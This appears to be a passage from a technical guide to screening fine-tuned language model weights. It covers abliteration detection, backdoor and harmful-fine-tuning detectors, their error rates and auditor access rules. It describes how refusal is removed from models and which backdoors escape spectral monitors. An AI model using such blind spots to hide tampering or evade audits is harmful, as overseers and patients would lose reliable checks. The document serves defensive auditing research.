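The auditor needs the right base model to compute ΔW correctly. Altaf found that the main release of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the model supposedly fine-tuned from it. An intermediate checkpoint in the same repository had a similarity of 0.995. The spectrum didn't reveal the error, because the difference between the unrelated models had almost the same stable rank as the real update. The hospital's auditor should therefore check the cosine similarity before interpreting ΔW.

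Even with the correct base model, an auditor can infer little about the purpose of the training from a concentrated update. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B on several kinds of data and measured the stable rank of each update as a fraction of its maximum.

| Training data | Stable rank of ΔW |
|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 0.436 |
| Instructions with answers | 0.097 |
| Python code | 0.094 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 |
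| Pairs of answers, one marked as preferred | 0.053 |
| The same pairs, with half the marks swapped at random | 0.055 |
| Wikipedia with the words shuffled | 0.042 |

All the updates are far from noise, but instruction training doesn't stand out from training on Wikipedia or code. The two preference runs look nearly identical, although only the first model learned the preferences. It ranked 65% of new pairs correctly, while the second ranked 51% correctly. Compared only with noise, every update would have looked remarkable. Rounding can also mislead. In OLMo 2's reinforcement-learning stage, 52% of the entries of ΔW are exactly zero in the released 16-bit files, and only 3% of the singular values exceed what rounding could produce.

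Some edits leave a distinctive spectrum. Abliteration stops a model from refusing requests by deleting the direction r that represents refusal. If r has length 1, the edit replaces W by W − rrᵀW, so ΔW has rank one. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measured how much of the sum of ΔW's squared singular values comes from the largest one. For such an edit, this share is 1. The measure separated 57 public models that no longer refused from 37 benign ones with an AUC of 0.90. Also measuring the model's internal response to harmful and harmless prompts raised the AUC to 0.95.

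The weight signal responds to any edit concentrated in one direction, including one that makes a model refuse more. The benign set contained no models edited this way. Hurtado calls the test "effective triage, not tamper-proofing" because it needs a trustworthy base model and a determined adversary can defeat it.

### Adding data

Once the auditor can run the model on suitable examples, they can answer most of the hospital's questions directly, for example by measuring accuracy on medical questions and counting how often the model refuses harmful requests. The spectrum then mainly helps the auditor decide where to look.

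In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the leading singular vectors of ΔW, the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. They record how strongly ordinary conversations activate these vectors and flag any prompt whose activations fall outside the usual range. When they instead used the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights, which doesn't require the base model, detection ranged from perfect for some models to near random for others.

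With the training data, an auditor could also run membership inference and search for leaked test questions. Computing a Hessian doesn't require that data, since any labelled examples will do, but rescaling the weights can change the Hessian's eigenvalues even when the model's outputs stay the same.

### What access evaluators have in 2026

Anyone can download the hospital's model, so an auditor already has the first level of access to it. Auditors rarely have that access to closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as access to a model's full activations, weights and architecture. It calls this access "currently highly limited" and says that even access through an ordinary programming interface remains at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, and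 only the highest includes white-box access. It suggests reserving that level for cases such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

The European Union has gone further, at least in law. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, either to check compliance when other information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may request access to model weights, source code and the means to inspect and modify the system while it runs. The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

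These powers belong to the Commission and the independent experts it appoints, so they don't help the hospital's auditor. The regulation's non-exhaustive list of examples also doesn't include training data, earlier checkpoints or reference models. An expert who received only the final weights would still be at the first level in the table.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose the auditor works for Hugging Face instead and has to screen 10,000 models, 1% of which have backdoors. Bulut's reviewer, which read a summary of each weight change and did not use a spectral threshold, caught 85% of one kind of backdoor and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean models. At those rates, it would flag 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 218 of the 9,900 clean ones.

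| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 85 | 15 |
| 9,900 clean models | 218 | 9,682 |

Only 85 of the 303 flags, or 28%, are correct. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the figure drops to about 4%. The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Bulut tested 320 clean models and puts the rate's 95% upper limit at 4.07%. At that limit, only 17% of the flags would be correct if 1% of models have backdoors. Hurtado's combined test detected 90% of altered models from unfamiliar families, with 11% false positives. If 1% of models were altered, about 8% of its flags would be correct.

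The hospital's auditor has only one model, but it contains 560 matrices. Testing each at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 28 alarms on average even if the model were sound. A report that lists 28 "anomalous" matrices may therefore contain only false alarms. Testing five metrics on each matrix would raise the expected number of false alarms to 140.

An auditor can avoid this problem by using reference models. The auditor records only the value for the most extreme matrix in each reference model and in the suspect. A sound model made in the same way as 19 reference models has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all their values. This holds for any number of matrices and any dependence between their spectra. Reaching a 1% level takes 99 reference models, which few auditors could afford to train at 70 billion parameters.

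### Harmful compliance, deception and dangerous capabilities

A hospital would most like to know whether the model might do harm. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) addresses part of this question in a preregistered experiment. Paul trained some adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to prefer harmful answers, and others to prefer unhelpful ones. A classifier using the norms, stable rank, entropy and singular vector directions of each adapter's weight update separated both groups from healthy adapters with an AUC of 1.00. Across 24 adapters, its score had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests.

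However, the healthy adapters had learned by imitating good answers, while the others had learned from pairs of answers, so the classifier could have been detecting the training method. Comparing the harmful adapters with the unhelpful ones avoids that problem and again gave an AUC of 1.00, but on only five test adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

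The classifier also failed on adapters that Paul made by a third method, without gradient training. These adapters left the model unable to write coherent text, yet the classifier rated every one of them healthier than every adapter trained on pairs (an AUC of 0.00).

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a score based on Paul's spectral statistics, without training a classifier on labelled adapters. They compared it with the size of the update and their own method, TRACE. The table gives AUCs averaged over four language models.

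| Comparison | Spectral statistics | Size of ΔW | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training and benign training | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Same prompts, with harmful answers or refusals | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| A different source of harmful data | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Entirely new training data | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The spectral statistics did slightly worse than the size of the update in every row. TRACE instead compares the directions of updates. It averages the updates of reference models trained only on harmful answers, does the same for harmless training, and finds the mixture of the two averages that best matches the suspect model's update. If the best mixture is 0.3 of the harmful average and 0.6 of the harmless one, the score is 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33. Bao and colleagues found that four to eight reference models of each kind were usually enough. Higher scores also correlated with more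 successful attacks on the model (0.72 to 0.93).

The weight updates ΔW and −ΔW have the same singular values, but if they are small, they push the model's outputs in opposite directions. An auditor therefore can't tell from the singular values alone whether a small update made the model more or less willing to help with a crime.

Complying with harmful requests is also different from deceiving users or pursuing harmful aims, and no published study appears to link weight spectra to the last two. For dangerous capabilities, the nearest evidence comes from Zhong and Raghunathan, who examined models that developers had trained to forget certain topics, including hazardous biology. Their monitor detected between 36% and 95% of questions about the forgotten topics, depending on the model. It runs the model on each question, so it can't measure a capability from the weights alone.

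### What a credible report would contain

Bulut's study is a useful pattern for an audit, because it fixed the decision threshold and the criteria for success before building the test models. It also tested the reviewer against simpler alternatives and reported that it couldn't show an advantage over them. A report to the hospital in the same spirit would include:

- the metric, the layers and the threshold, with proof that the auditor chose them before opening the suspect model;
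- the software version, the numerical precision, and the way the auditor scaled and reshaped each matrix;
- the individual results for reference models with the same base, training method and adapter rank, and a similar amount of training;
- the results of trivial baselines, such as parameter count and the size of ΔW;
- confidence intervals for the detection and false-alarm rates, the kinds of fault they cover, and the assumed share of faulty models;
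- the results of behavioural tests prompted by the spectral findings, including tests that found nothing.

The auditor could then write, for example, that the change in one output matrix was more concentrated than in any matrix from 19 ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model, although the overall size of the change was normal. The auditor could also report that the model refused 40% fewer harmful requests than the base model's official chat version. The concentrated change justified the extra testing, but the hospital can act on the drop in refusals even if that change was a coincidence.

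### Triage and false assurance

Spectral screening makes the most sense when there are many models to check and the proper test takes a lot of computation. Preen and Smith have in mind secure research centres, which may need to check many candidate models before releasing any, and running a full privacy attack on each would be computationally demanding. They also describe their earlier work on decision-tree models, in which measures that needed little computation missed many risky models, but most of the models they flagged were risky. An auditor can therefore use a flag from such a measure as grounds to stop a release early, but can't approve a model just because it wasn't flagged.

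The saving in work is less clear for backdoors. In the screening example, following up the 303 flagged models takes far less work than testing all 10,000. But Bulut's twelve-pass check found more backdoors than reading the weights did, and it takes so little compute that the auditor may as well run it on every model.

A passing result can falsely reassure an auditor. In the example, an unflagged model has a 0.15% chance of containing a backdoor, down from 1%, but that figure assumes the test can detect every kind of backdoor. Bulut's reviewer caught none of the backdoors that changed a single character of a web address. If half of the 100 backdoors in the example were equally undetectable, 57 or 58 would get through, and an unflagged model would have a 0.6% chance of containing one. The auditor doesn't know what proportion of backdoors are undetectable, and so can't calculate the real figure.

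Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining model inspection with checking where data and models came from, filtering inputs, and monitoring after deployment. The hospital needs those safeguards whether or not the spectra look normal. If it drops one of them because of the auditor's report, its patients are less safe than they would have been without the screening.
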